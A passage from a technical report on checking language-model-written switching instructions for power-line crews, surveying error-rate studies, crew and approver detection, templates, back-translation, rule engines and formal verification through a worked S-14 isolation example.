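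Newer models seem to make fewer errors. In 2024, Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek introduced a set of records and found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts from several open models with seven billion parameters. Song and colleagues later used the same set, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per text across the same five kinds of record, so at most 57% of its texts contained an error. In the test by Kochelka and colleagues, a nine-billion-parameter model from 2026 scored slightly higher for faithfulness than the larger Llama 4 Scout from 2025. Neither test included texts by the strongest commercial models of late 2026, whose error rates could well be lower still.

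### Tests closer to field work

*Power Robot Operation Ticket Intelligent Understanding and Execution System* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of real switching documents, but its software reads operation tickets instead of writing them and turns them into actions for robots. Depending on the software's confidence level, the robot acts alone, works under supervision, waits for confirmation of each step or hands over to an expert. The researchers work for China Southern Power Grid Technology and published the study in a journal of South China University of Technology.

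The researchers tested the system on 800 real tickets from high-voltage substations. They report 95.8% for understanding accuracy, 92.4% for successful execution and 94.5% for risk identification. If these are shares of tickets, the system misunderstood about 34 of the 800 and failed to carry out about 61. They also report improvements of over 6.6% in understanding and 10.7% in execution compared with older expert systems and with language models used alone, including Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1, though current models might narrow that gap.

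None of the three figures measures how often written instructions contain errors. Software can misread a well-written ticket, and a robot can fail to execute a ticket that the software understood, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the ticket was wrong. The result is more useful as a warning about any check that relies on software to read an instruction back, since the software can misread it.

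Uddin had three models each write construction programs for 150 invented requests, phrased as if they came from safety managers, foremen and workers. People were meant to act on the programs' output, but 142 of the 450 programs (31.56%) gave no clear directive. A program might give a maximum load, for example, without stating whether the actual load was safe, which left the worker to make the comparison the program was supposed to make. The rate was 22.67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32% for GPT-4o mini and 40% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three were small models, and were old by the end of 2026.

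The same programs often used site details that the models had invented, such as a soil type nobody had supplied. This happened in 64.7% of the programs for safety managers and 87.3% of those for workers, whose requests left out more. Uddin had told the models to fill gaps with test values, so the rates are inflated, but the difference between the groups suggests that models invent more when a request omits more. A model writing instructions from a plan may likewise invent a value for an empty field.

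Kapoor, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, compared GPT-4o with an assistant that could look things up in machine manuals. Experts rated answers to questions about operating the equipment from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct). GPT-4o averaged 4.14 and the assistant 4.58. The experts also found several critical errors in GPT-4o's answers about safety-related settings, and fewer in the assistant's.

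Some answers were worse than the averages show. One question was about a button labelled "MCF OVERRIDE", which operators use during setup to move a machine part called the car away from the forming station. GPT-4o's answer was that the button gave manual control of the platen, the plate that presses the material, while the assistant's was that it temporarily bypassed the limits on mold-closing force. Both answers scored 2. Either explanation would sound plausible to someone who had never used the button, and access to the manual did not prevent the mistake.

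Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 991 questions about repairing phones and computers and recovering data. Professional technicians wrote reference answers. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it sometimes recommended risky disk-repair tools before telling the user to copy the drive, an ordering error that can destroy the data. Llama 4 Maverick often left out the copying step.

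The answers were especially weak on warnings. For phone repair, fewer than a quarter of the answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 counted as safe, often because they lacked adequate warnings about batteries. More complete answers were not necessarily safer. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, may have favoured the winning model, which came from the same company.

These models had to choose the steps themselves, so the results don't measure how well the models would word a plan. The results do suggest that a newer model can't be relied on to restore a missing precaution from its own knowledge. If the record for the S-14 job lacked the voltage test, a very capable model might add it, but D'Souza and colleagues' design would forbid this, and other designs wouldn't ensure it.

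### How small error rates add up

A low error rate for each detail can still produce many faulty instructions, because one wrong detail is enough. Let n be the number of safety-relevant fields in a plan and p the chance that the model gets any one of them wrong. A field is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all n fields are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

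The plan for S-14 has eight actions, six places and six conditions, for a total of 20 fields, not counting the column for who does the work. If each field has a 0.5% chance of being wrong (p = 0.5%), the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. For a job with 100 such fields, it would be about 39%. To bring the chance below 1% for the 20-field job, the model would have to get no more than about one field in 2,000 wrong.

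The 0.5% is only an illustration. The rates from Kochelka and colleagues can't replace it because they are shares of whole texts, not of single fields.

Real errors may also cluster. A model that misreads S-14 as S-41 in step 1 may repeat the mistake in step 6, which puts two wrong fields in the same faulty instruction. If fields always failed in pairs, the chance of a faulty instruction for the 20-field job would fall to about 4.9%. The chance must lie between 0.5%, if all the fields fail together, and 10%, if no two ever fail in the same instruction. Assuming that errors are independent therefore gives close to the highest possible rate of faulty instructions.

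Clustering has disadvantages too. An instruction that has S-41 in both places is internally consistent, so it looks less suspicious than one with a single slip. Errors can also cluster by type of job. If a model handles routine jobs perfectly but often fails on jobs with two possible supplies, a low overall error rate will give the approver false confidence about the jobs with two supplies.

### Does fluent wording hide errors?

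It seems plausible that smooth prose would hide mistakes that a raw table would expose. The following version of the S-14 job has three errors:

"Open switch S-41. Test the line between S-14 and S-15 for voltage and, if there is none, apply grounds. Repair the line, remove the grounds, report to the dispatcher that the line is clear, and close S-14."

The instructions give the wrong switch number, omit the check of S-15, and don't tell the crew to wait for the dispatcher's order. In the plan's format, the missing order would leave an empty cell next to CLOSE S-14, and the missing check might leave a gap in the step numbers, unless the software had renumbered them. But the wrong switch number, S-41, would be no easier to spot in a table than in a sentence, and a reader who didn't know the abbreviations could miss a lot in a table as cramped as some of EPRI's field forms. The claim is therefore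 most plausible for missing conditions and steps.

No experiment seems to have given one group a fluent instruction and another the raw plan, with the same errors in both. The closest is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 125 participants judged whether ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and identified the faulty step in any they judged wrong. The researchers used existing solutions with deliberate errors, such as a missing step or a wrong operation, and assigned each participant to one format.

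| Format | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in highlighted steps, shown one at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram helped most, which supports the idea that structure exposes errors. But more than half of the improvement appeared even when the explanation stayed in prose and the software only divided it into steps and highlighted the figures. The three better formats were also interactive and kept a summary of the problem on the screen, so Zhou and colleagues can't separate the effects of structure from those of the other aids. A plain printed table has none of these aids. The participants could also work out every answer from the problem in front of them, while a crew can't work out from the text that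 S-41 should be S-14.

Evidence from engineering documents supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models write parts of a systems engineering document and compared the results with an expert's version. When the models were prompted carefully, language-processing software could not tell their text from the expert's. A close reading then revealed numbers without any basis and requirements that were far too specific. The researchers warn that such faults could be hard to detect, but they did not measure how many readers would miss them.

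People check a text faster when each value is linked to its source. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), 60 annotators checked summaries of basketball games against the game statistics. The researchers had replaced some values with others that differed by no more than two, an error about as small as writing S-15 for S-14. Annotators whose text linked each value to the matching statistic worked faster and found the task easier. The annotators had the correct data on screen, which an approver usually would have but a crew with only the text would not.

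## Which errors a crew can detect on site

A crew that doesn't have the plan can still check an instruction against its training, a voltage tester, the number plates on the equipment and what its members know of the area. Each of these exposes only some errors. Nobody appears to have measured which errors line crews catch, so the following comparison is based on the information available to the crew, the approver and the software in the S-14 job. It assumes that the approver and the software have the plan and that the crew has only the text. It covers the errors each could detect, which may be many more than they would detect on a busy night.

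| Error | Crew | Approver | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier or number | Yes, if no such device exists nearby; otherwise only with a diagram or local knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Missing step | If the step is standard practice; a measurement may reveal the danger | Yes | Yes |
| Changed order | If a safety rule fixes the order | Yes | Yes |
| Lost condition | If the condition is a standing rule | Yes | Usually, though conditions can be worded in many ways |
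| Unsupported addition | If it conflicts with a rule or the site | Yes, but sensible advice is easy to let through | Partly |
| Vague reference | Only if the crew knows of both devices | Yes, with a diagram | Yes, if every step must contain a device number |
| Outdated version | Only with a version number and a way to ask for the current one | If somebody reports the change | Yes |
| Faithful wording of a wrong plan | Often, if the mistake concerns the site | If the plan breaks a rule or clashes with other work | Only if the rule is in the software and the data are right |

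### Checking without the plan

Crews are best placed to catch steps in the wrong order when a safety rule sets the order. According to *Grounding for Employee Protection*, an article in the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*, US rules require workers to verify that a line has no voltage before they install any ground, unless the line already has grounds on it. A trained crew would see that an instruction to ground first was wrong without checking another document. Other sequences depend on the network. To move customers from one line to another, a crew may have to close the new supply before opening the old one, or the reverse, and needs the plan to know which.

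Crews can likewise detect some lost conditions but not others. Waiting for the dispatcher before closing S-14 is a standing rule, so an experienced crew would probably call even if the text left it out. But if the plan allowed S-14 to close only after 6 p.m., because the line would be overloaded before then, and the text left out the time, the crew could not detect the omission from any rule, measurement or view of the site.

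Crews can't easily tell from the text whether the model has added something, because they don't know what was in the plan. They will discover an invented location when they get there, and their training should make them doubt an added statement that a look from the road is enough. They probably won't notice an invented precaution that sounds sensible.

### "Open S-41"

Suppose the model has written S-41 instead of S-14 in every step. If the network has no S-41, or the only one is two hours' drive away, the crew will discover the error before touching any equipment.

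If there is an S-41 on the next road, the text looks fine. The crew drives there, finds a plate marked S-41 and sees that the switch is closed, as expected. Bonneville's comparison of the plate with the order doesn't reveal the error either, because the order itself names the wrong switch. The crew opens S-41 and cuts off customers who had power.

The crew has two more chances to notice the error. The next steps refer to the line "between S-41 and S-15", and anyone with a diagram could see that no such section exists. The voltage test should also show that the damaged section is live, because S-14 is still closed. After a storm, however, a breaker nearer the substation may already have cut off the whole line. The crew will then measure no voltage and carry on, and closing that breaker will energise the section, with only the grounds to protect the crew.

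If only step 1 is wrong, the mention of S-14 in later steps suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because the instructions for many jobs include switches that the crew doesn't operate.

### The missing check of S-15

Without the check of S-15, the instruction has five steps, numbered one to five. Each step is correct and follows sensibly from the one before, so a crew reading the text for consistency would not notice that a step is missing.

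A trained worker may still notice the gap. The OSHA rule for power-line work requires employers to train each worker in the safety practices for his or her job, including looking for every source that could feed the line. A worker needs only that training to ask whether there is another source, but finding out requires a diagram, a walk along the line or a memory of where S-15 is.

The voltage test is a second safeguard, but its result depends on the neighbouring line as well as on S-15:

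| S-15 | Neighbouring line | Test result | What the crew learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Live or dead | No voltage | Nothing |
| Closed | Live | Voltage | The line has another supply |
| Closed | Dead | No voltage | Nothing, and the section becomes live if somebody restores the neighbouring line |

The case in the third row is quite possible after a storm that has damaged both lines. The first row is the usual case. The job goes well, but nobody learns that a step was missing, because the test can detect a live line but not an omission in the instructions. The model may then leave the step out again.

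### What crews know that planners don't

Planners work from records, which are often out of date. The track to S-14 may be under water. A second pole may be leaning where nobody has reported damage. The wind may be too strong to lift a worker in a bucket truck, or somebody may have closed S-15 by hand during the night and told no one. A crew can discover all of this on site, and a local crew may know some of it before setting out.

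The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is an extreme case of a record that differed from the equipment. *P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how a relief valve stuck open but its indicator lights did not show this. Much of the reactor's coolant escaped through the valve. The operators in the control room had other cues but did not know enough about the whole plant to interpret them. A dispatcher whose screen shows S-15 as open is in a similar position, except that a line worker can go and look at the blades.

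A crew at the pole can detect errors in the plan as well as in its wording, because what they see there doesn't depend on the plan. The solver, the approver and the checking software usually share one network model, so all three can miss a mistake in it. The crew doesn't need to know the source of an error to catch it. Bonneville's rule to stop when a switch is in an unexpected position works equally well whether the solver used old data or the language model miscopied a row.

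Crews can also be wrong about a plan. They see only their own stretch of line, so they can't judge whether the neighbouring line can carry more load. The people who know the area best may mistake an unusual step for an error, for example because they have never seen anyone close a particular switch. Training can mislead people too. Boring and Gertman also describe a 2010 fire at the H.B. Robinson nuclear plant, where operators re-energised faulty equipment and started a second fire, partly because earlier simulator training had taught them to expect the wrong response from the plant. Local knowledge therefore justifies asking about a step, but not changing it without asking.

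### What gets in the way

A check that takes five minutes per switch adds an hour to a job with twelve switches, while customers wait without power. Under time pressure, crews are likely to skip checks that require leaving the work area, such as walking the line to look for another supply. They are more likely to keep doing the voltage test because it is quick and already part of the job.

Visiting crews lose a different set of checks, the ones that depend on local knowledge. After a large storm, utilities often bring in crews from other regions. These crews can know the safety rules as well as any local crew, so they should still object to an instruction to ground a line before testing it. But they may not know that there is an S-41 on the next road or an S-15 over the hill. Errors of this kind therefore become harder to catch when a utility has the most instructions to write and the most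 reason to automate the writing.

A crew that lacks basic facts about an installation has little to check generated instructions against. According to Electrical Contractor's *Keeping Everyone in the Loop*, experts at the US regulator OSHA believe that missing information from the hiring company contributed to many injuries among electrical contractors. The magazine's *Information Transfer Responsibilities* quotes OSHA's view that contractors and their workers should know an installation's special characteristics before they arrive. OSHA's *Communication and Coordination* says that temporary workers, such as delivery drivers and seasonal warehouse staff, are often unfamiliar with a job's hazards and face a higher risk of injury. None of these sources concerns generated text.

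Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-45-067* requires a company that hires a contractor to tell the contractor about certain safety-related characteristics of its installation before work begins, and to find them out if they aren't in its records. For certain other conditions, the company only has to share what it already knows. An S-15 that somebody closed without reporting it could easily fall outside a duty limited in this way.

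Language can limit checking even when the instruction is in the worker's own language. OSHA's *Temporary Worker Initiative Bulletin No. 4* requires safety training in a language and vocabulary the worker understands, and a model could help write instructions that way too. But the approver may then be unable to read the crew's version, and the crew may be unable to read the plan or the notes on the diagram. Each can check only the documents in their own language, unless somebody on the crew reads both languages or the device numbers and plan entries stay the same in every version.

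Screen size matters because workers need to see a switching order and its diagram together to compare them. A phone can fit six steps, but not a long order and its diagram, so the worker has to remember a number from one while looking for it in the other, and can easily confuse S-14 with S-41. There seem to be no direct measurements of how screen size affects checking by line crews.

### Do added reasons help?

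A reason helps a crew detect an error if it contains a fact that they can compare with the site. "Open S-14 to isolate the broken pole on Mill Road" would make a crew at S-41 suspicious if that switch was on a different road with no broken pole. "Open S-41 to make the work area safe" could apply to any switch, so it gives the crew nothing to check.

The type of reason given also matters. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) showed videos of simulated robot vessels to 21 people from the robotics industry and universities. When captions explained what a vessel was doing and why, viewers answered 76% of questions correctly, including every question about the reasons for its decisions, but only 47% of those about where the vessel and nearby objects were. When viewers could instead ask why the vessel hadn't done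 something else, they got 78% of the location questions right. Guessing would have scored 33%, but no group watched without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations added. It does suggest that people can understand a decision well and still be unsure where things are, so a crew member might understand the reason for a step and still choose the wrong switch.

A reason can also sound right but be wrong. Powell and Riccardi (2025) tested this in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems leveraging the reasoning capabilities of large language models*, using ten benchmark schedules in which 15 to 30 jobs shared 15 or 20 machines. They gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1 the start times and durations, then asked questions such as whether two jobs on a machine could swap start times. Each answer had to begin with yes or no and then give an explanation. A program checked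 the yes or no by working out whether the change was possible.

GPT-4 was right 59% of the time and LLaMA-3.1 35%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Yet both models scored about 0.95 out of 1 for "completeness", with LLaMA-3.1 slightly higher. Half of this score depended on repeating the job and machine numbers from the question, and the other half on using similar words. On one schedule with 20 jobs, LLaMA-3.1 got every question about swaps wrong and still averaged 0.94 for completeness.

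An explanation of a switching step could be complete in the same sense, with S-41 and S-15 in all the right places. Powell and Riccardi did not score whether the reasons were correct, so some of the right answers may also have come with wrong reasons. The test involved no workers, and both models were old by late 2026. Current models would probably do much better, but an explanation can still contain all the expected details and support the wrong answer.

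#### A plausible reason and the solver's reason

If a solver rejected an alternative, the alternative either broke one of the solver's limits or scored no better than the chosen plan. Making the solver try the alternative shows which.

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a plan for people who use planning models but didn't write them. When a user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, a language model adds that choice to the problem as a requirement. The solver runs again, and the language model explains how the result changed. In the S-14 job, a crew might ask why it can't open S-13, which is closer to the road. The solver would run with S-13 open and S-14 closed, and the result might be that 200 more customers lose power, which would be the real reason. A language model that hadn't run the solver might say that S-13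 was in poor condition, a plausible answer with no basis.

One of OptiChat's published answers gives one reason that the solver established and one that it didn't. A user asked why a company should build two centres for handling returned products instead of one. The solver tried to find a plan with at most one centre and found that none was possible. The answer reported this correctly, then added that a single centre "might not have sufficient capacity". The solver hadn't shown that capacity was the problem. Solvers can identify a smallest set of conflicting limits, and OptiChat already uses this method when a user's original problem has no solution. Using it here could have replaced the guess with the actual conflict.

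Even with a solver, the system often answered the wrong question. Chen and colleagues tested it on 172 questions about 24 planning models, with questions and answers written by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who knew the field. On "why not" questions, accuracy ranged from 54.1% with GPT-4o to 78.4% with o3. Across all question types, 65% of o3's errors were errors of logic, in which the request was valid but didn't match what the user meant. A crew would find such errors hard to spot, because the answer would come from a real calculation about a different switch.

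When Chen and colleagues removed the ready-made functions for common questions and had the model write its own code, o3's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 33.3% on how to repair an impossible plan, and from 94.4% to zero on how sensitive a result was to small changes. A utility that wants to give crews reasons would therefore do better to build a few tested questions into the software, such as "What else can feed this section?", than to have a language model write new code for each question. The answers would still depend on the network model, so if the record wrongly shows S-15 as open, even the solver's actual reason for leaving out the check will be wrong about the site.

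#### Explanations that readers accept

COMPASS, the University of York prototype, chooses how to explain a plan by estimating what the reader will accept. It selects a tone, a level of detail and a format, and gives each option a value:

value = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

Here r is the estimated share of similar readers who accepted that option before. The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's estimated attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly suits them and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration by Vázquez and colleagues, rejections of paragraph explanations rose from 8 to 57 while acceptances rose from 29 to 34. This lowered r from 0.77 to 0.38, and the system switched to a step-by-step list. When the system predicted that the same reader was tired after a long day, it changed to short bullet points.

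The formula doesn't measure whether the explanation is right or whether the reader could find a mistake in it. Shortening the text for a tired crew is sensible if it removes padding, but it might also remove the check of S-15 because that looks like a detail. The reader profiles also fit crews poorly. The non-expert profile assumes that readers need analogies and simple terms, but a line worker may know nothing about planning software and far more about switches than the person who wrote it.

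The user study suggests that readers are poor judges of how much a text leaves out. In the construction example, 12 of the 19 participants who received a detailed explanation thought it was a summary. They had nothing to compare it with, and neither does a crew that has only the text. Vazquez treats faithfulness as an open question, partly because many automatic measures need a reference text and a new plan doesn't have one.

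### The minimum source data

To check an instruction, a crew needs a small amount of data from the plan and the network record beside the text. For the S-14 job, this could be:

| Data | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Version and time | Version 3, 04:10 | An outdated instruction, if the crew can ask for the current version |
| The plan's own row for each step | CLOSE, S-14, crew, dispatcher's order only | Missing steps, lost conditions, changed order and additions |
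| Location, purpose and expected position of each switch | S-14, Mill Road, isolates the broken pole, now closed | A wrong switch number |
| A small diagram with every known supply | Normal supply, S-14, damage, S-15, neighbouring line | A missing check or a vague reference |
| Source and time of each switch position | S-15: open by default, not confirmed since the storm | A plan based on old data |

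Ordinary code should copy these data from the records. If a language model writes them, it may put the wrong switch, S-41, in both the instruction and the data, and the two will agree. The code must also take the switch number from the plan, not from the finished text. Otherwise it will look up S-41 and return that switch's address, which will match the mistaken instruction.

All of this won't fit on a phone screen at once, so the version, the diagram and any unconfirmed switch positions should probably appear first, with the plan's rows one tap away. Unconfirmed positions belong in that first view because a crew can't recheck everything and needs to know where to start. If the entry for S-15 reads "open by default, not confirmed since the storm" instead of just "open", even a visiting crew has a reason to check it before the other switches.

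## Automatic checks on instructions and the records they leave

Software can compare an instruction with its plan in seconds, before a crew sees the text. Nobody appears to have measured how well such checks work on instructions for field crews. The evidence comes from machine manuals, computer programs, planning puzzles and robots, so this report again uses the S-14 job to illustrate what each check could catch.

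### Templates and protected fields

With a template, a language model can't miswrite a switch number because ordinary code inserts the number instead. A person writes each sentence once and leaves gaps, which the code fills from the plan. For example, the row "CLOSE, S-14, dispatcher's order only" selects the sentence "Close switch ___ only when the dispatcher orders it", and the code inserts S-14. If the code and the sentences are right, the text can't contain a wrong number, skip or reorder a step, lose a condition or add advice. But if the plan is outdated or dangerous, the instructions will be too, and they will read as well as instructions from a good plan.

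Protected fields leave a language model some freedom over the wording. The model writes a sentence with a marker where the switch number belongs, and code later replaces the marker with the number. The code also checks that each step contains its own markers and no others. This protects the number but not the words around it. For example, "When you have reported, close [device]" would pass the check because it has the right marker, even though it omits the dispatcher's order.

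Developers can also restrict a model to a fixed grammar and vocabulary. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) describes a method for doing this when a model writes plans. In four simulated test settings with a small model, Llama 3 8B, the method eliminated formatting errors and invented names that were the model's fault. For switching, this would prevent the model from naming a switch that doesn't exist, but it could still name S-41 if the network has one, because S-41 would be in the vocabulary.

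### When a template is enough

There is a good case for using a template instead of a language model where a template will do. The S-14 job has eight actions, so it needs about eight sentence patterns. An engineer can check these once, whereas a model can make a new mistake in every text. A mistake in a pattern will affect every instruction that uses it, but this also makes a test likely to find it before the first job. Crews also get to know fixed wording, so a change stands out.

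Templates don't have to be hard to read or limited to one language, which are the usual objections to them. The field forms that EPRI collected were cryptic because people had abbreviated them, but a utility can write its patterns as full sentences. If it needs 40 patterns in six languages, that makes 240 sentences, which a language model could draft and bilingual engineers can review once.

A better argument for using a language model is that some of what a crew needs has no pattern. An engineer may have noted that the track to S-14 is under water and the crew should come from the north, or a crew may ask a question that nobody foresaw. Code can paste in a note unchanged, but it can't shorten five notes, translate them or answer the question. This argues for using templates for the steps, since a garbled switching step can kill someone, and a language model for the text around them, where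 a garbled note about a flooded track wastes an hour. By this standard, the case study by D'Souza and colleagues didn't need a model for its six one-sentence steps, since each could have been produced from a template.

### Matching numbers, actions and order

If a model does write the steps, the simplest check is to match them against the plan. Software splits the text into steps, picks out every device number, quantity and action word, and compares them in order with the plan's rows. In the version of the S-14 job with three errors, the plan's first row requires OPEN S-14, but the software finds S-41. The second row requires CONFIRM OPEN S-15, but the software finds a voltage test, so a step is missing.

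The check misses the third error. The last row requires CLOSE S-14, and the text includes that step but leaves out the wait for the dispatcher's order. Searching for the word "dispatcher" wouldn't catch the omission, because the crew is told to report to the dispatcher in the same sentence. Exact matching works well for numbers, missing steps and the order of steps, but poorly for conditions, which people can word in many ways. It also misses added advice that mentions no number or device.

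A strict matcher would also reject the faithful instruction, because step 5 in the plan applies to the section from S-14 to S-15, while the instruction refers only to "the line". Writing out the device names in full in every step would fix this, and although the wording is clumsy, it also removes vague references.

The same approach works for calculated values. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that software report a number only if a trusted solver or simulator produced it and it passed an explicit check. They argue that a model writes right and wrong numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the solver again.

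Harmless changes in format can set off these checks. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested several checks on translated manuals for farm machinery. A simple comparison of numbers and units caught the planted changes, but it also raised alerts when a translation wrote "N·m" instead of "Nm" or put a space in a long number. A utility can avoid most of these false alerts by requiring one format for every value.

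### Back-translation

Back-translation can catch a lost condition because it compares meanings instead of words. A language model receives the instruction and the plan's column headings, but not the plan. It fills in the rows, and ordinary code compares them with the original. If the instruction says "report to the dispatcher that the line is clear, and close S-14", the model should produce a last row that doesn't require the dispatcher's order. The original row does require it, so the software holds the instruction back.

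The check fails if the model fills in what such plans usually contain. It then writes "dispatcher's order only" even though that restriction isn't in the text, so the rows match and the check misses the error. Oksanen's study shows how easily this can happen. It used 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, such as "should" in place of "must", a missing "not" or a missing condition. A small model translated each passage back into English, and Oksanen tested whether the error was still visible there. Oksanen then trained the same model on the manufacturer's other manuals and repeated the test. In a second approach, the model read the English and the translation together and reported any difference, again before and after training.

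| Planted error | Visible after back-translation: untrained → trained | Found by direct comparison: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened | 94% → 30% | 20% → 96% |
| "Not" removed | 85% → 66% | 28% → 98% |
| Unit changed | 100% → 88% | 15% → 62% |
| All six types | 81% → 65% | 19% → 91% |

Training raised the back-translator's translation scores but made it worse at its task. It had learned the manuals' English so well that 21.1% of its translations of unaltered text were word-for-word copies of the original, up from 1.3%. A utility that trained a back-translator on its own past switching orders could have the same problem, though the size of the effect may differ because the model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters and the manuals came from one manufacturer.

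Hiding the original request from the model that restates a text can also help a check catch errors. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do or what a theorem claims. One model put each specification into English without seeing the original request, and a second compared that English version with the request. The score averaged the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of defective ones rejected. The pair scored 87.9% to 93.1% across four formal languages, while a single call to a model that saw everything at once and had the same guidance scored 83.0% to 88.9%. When the first model could see the request, the share of defective specifications the pair caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The advantage over a single call almost vanished in a variant of the method that used a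 stronger model as the judge.

To be faithful to the plan, the text must include everything in the plan and add nothing to it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) checks both, clause by clause, for statements about programs. Checking for additions is harder with crew instructions, because advice such as "a look from the road is enough" fits none of the plan's columns. The form needs an extra column for such advice and anything else that doesn't fit.

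*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates text into logic, back into text and into logic again, then uses a solver to compare the two logical versions. It treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, since a translator can make the same mistake twice. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 safety requirements for a dialysis system passed this kind of round-trip check. The result is encouraging evidence that the translation was accurate, but it can't show that the requirements themselves were right.

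### Checking the plan against rules

To catch a dangerous plan, software has to compare it with the rules for the work. For the S-14 job, an engineer might write:

- No grounds on a section before a voltage test on that section.
- No repair until every switch that could connect the section to a supply is open.
- No closing of a switch next to a section that still has grounds on it.

A rule engine goes through the plan row by row and tracks what each row changes. If the solver left out step 2, nothing in the plan establishes that S-15 is open, so the second rule fails. Only this automatic check reliably finds the missing step when both the plan and the text omit it. The check needs a record that S-15 exists, and it must not accept the switch's normal position as proof that the switch is open.

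The main weakness of automatic checks is their limited coverage. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe a rule checker for railway signalling data at the French company CLEARSY. They took 147 rules from the European specifications and found that only 43 could be checked with track data alone. They had formalised 22 of those. They also tested 42 rules, some from the specifications and some from engineering practice, on a data set with planted errors. Of these, 28 passed and seven failed, each because of a planted error. The other seven did not apply to anything in the data set.

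The software reports those seven separately instead of counting them as passed. This could matter a great deal for switching, because if the record lists no generators, the software can't test a rule about them, and a green tick would suggest that somebody had ruled out the generator at the farm.

#### What formal verification adds

A rule engine usually follows one course of events, while a model checker, the tool used in formal verification, works through every course that a description allows. Suppose the description of the S-14 job omits step 2 and allows S-15 to be open or closed at the start. The checker will report a counterexample in which S-15 is closed, the neighbouring line happens to be dead during the voltage test, and the crew starts a repair on a section that could become live at any time. If S-15 is always open in the description, the checker finds no such case and passes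 the plan.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) at the bank J.P. Morgan had language models prepare these descriptions. GPT-5 translated each plan from ordinary language into a set of states and a goal in logic, and a model checker then decided whether the plan was valid. The plans came from a standard set of planning puzzles. GPT-5's output was unusable in 6.87% of cases. In the rest, the verdict was right 95.89% of the time, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.3%. If the unusable cases are counted as failures, about 89% of plans got a correct verdict.

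GPT-5 did better without the model checker. When it was asked directly whether each plan was valid, it had an F1 score of 99.65% and took about a third of the time. Translating a plan into logic adds a step that can fail, and in some cases GPT-5's logic passed the checker without fully reflecting the plan. Formal verification still gives an engineer the states, the rule and the counterexample to inspect, rather than only a verdict of "valid".

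#### How a translation into logic goes wrong

The proof applies to the logical version of the instruction, so it is reliable only if the translation is accurate. For example, "close S-14 only when the dispatcher orders it" might be carelessly translated as "the dispatcher will give the order at some time, and the crew will close S-14 at some time", which allows the crew to close the switch before the order. The correct translation is "the crew does not close S-14 until the dispatcher has given the order". Both translations are well-formed logic, so the model checker accepts either as input.

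Small changes in wording can change the translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) tried five rewordings of "requests will not be granted", such as "no request shall be granted", and did not always get the same result. It can expose some of these mistakes by looking for contradictions among the translated rules, but a wrong rule often doesn't contradict the others. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) found a similar pattern in programs written for solvers. The model could usually repair a program that crashed or found no plan, but programs that ran and gave a wrong plan were a persistent problem because nothing signalled an error.

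Rules can also be correct but too weak. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. All 182 defective specifications in one of their test sets passed formal verification. Likewise, a switching plan that never closes S-14 breaks none of the three safety rules above but leaves the customers without power.

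Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, tested the whole process on simulated farm robots. One language model wrote the robot's plan, a second wrote the rules in logic from the same request, and a third judged whether the rules matched the request. A model checker then tested the plan against the rules. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, but in only two of five on each of two loosely worded missions. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field about 285 feet long. The resulting plan ran past the edge because no rule covered the boundary, although the models had the field's dimensions. Zuzuárregui and Carpin count what appears to be the same mission as a success in all five attempts.

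One remedy is to ask people to confirm the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) translates a user's rule into logic and then back into ordinary language for the user to approve. The 12 participants viewed the results more favorably, but their opinions don't measure how many mistranslations they would have noticed.

Utilities can avoid much of this difficulty. A solver's plan is already structured, so ordinary code can pass it to a model checker. There are few rules for isolating and grounding a line, and they change slowly, so engineers can write them by hand and have colleagues review them.

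### Rules in the prompt or rules in code

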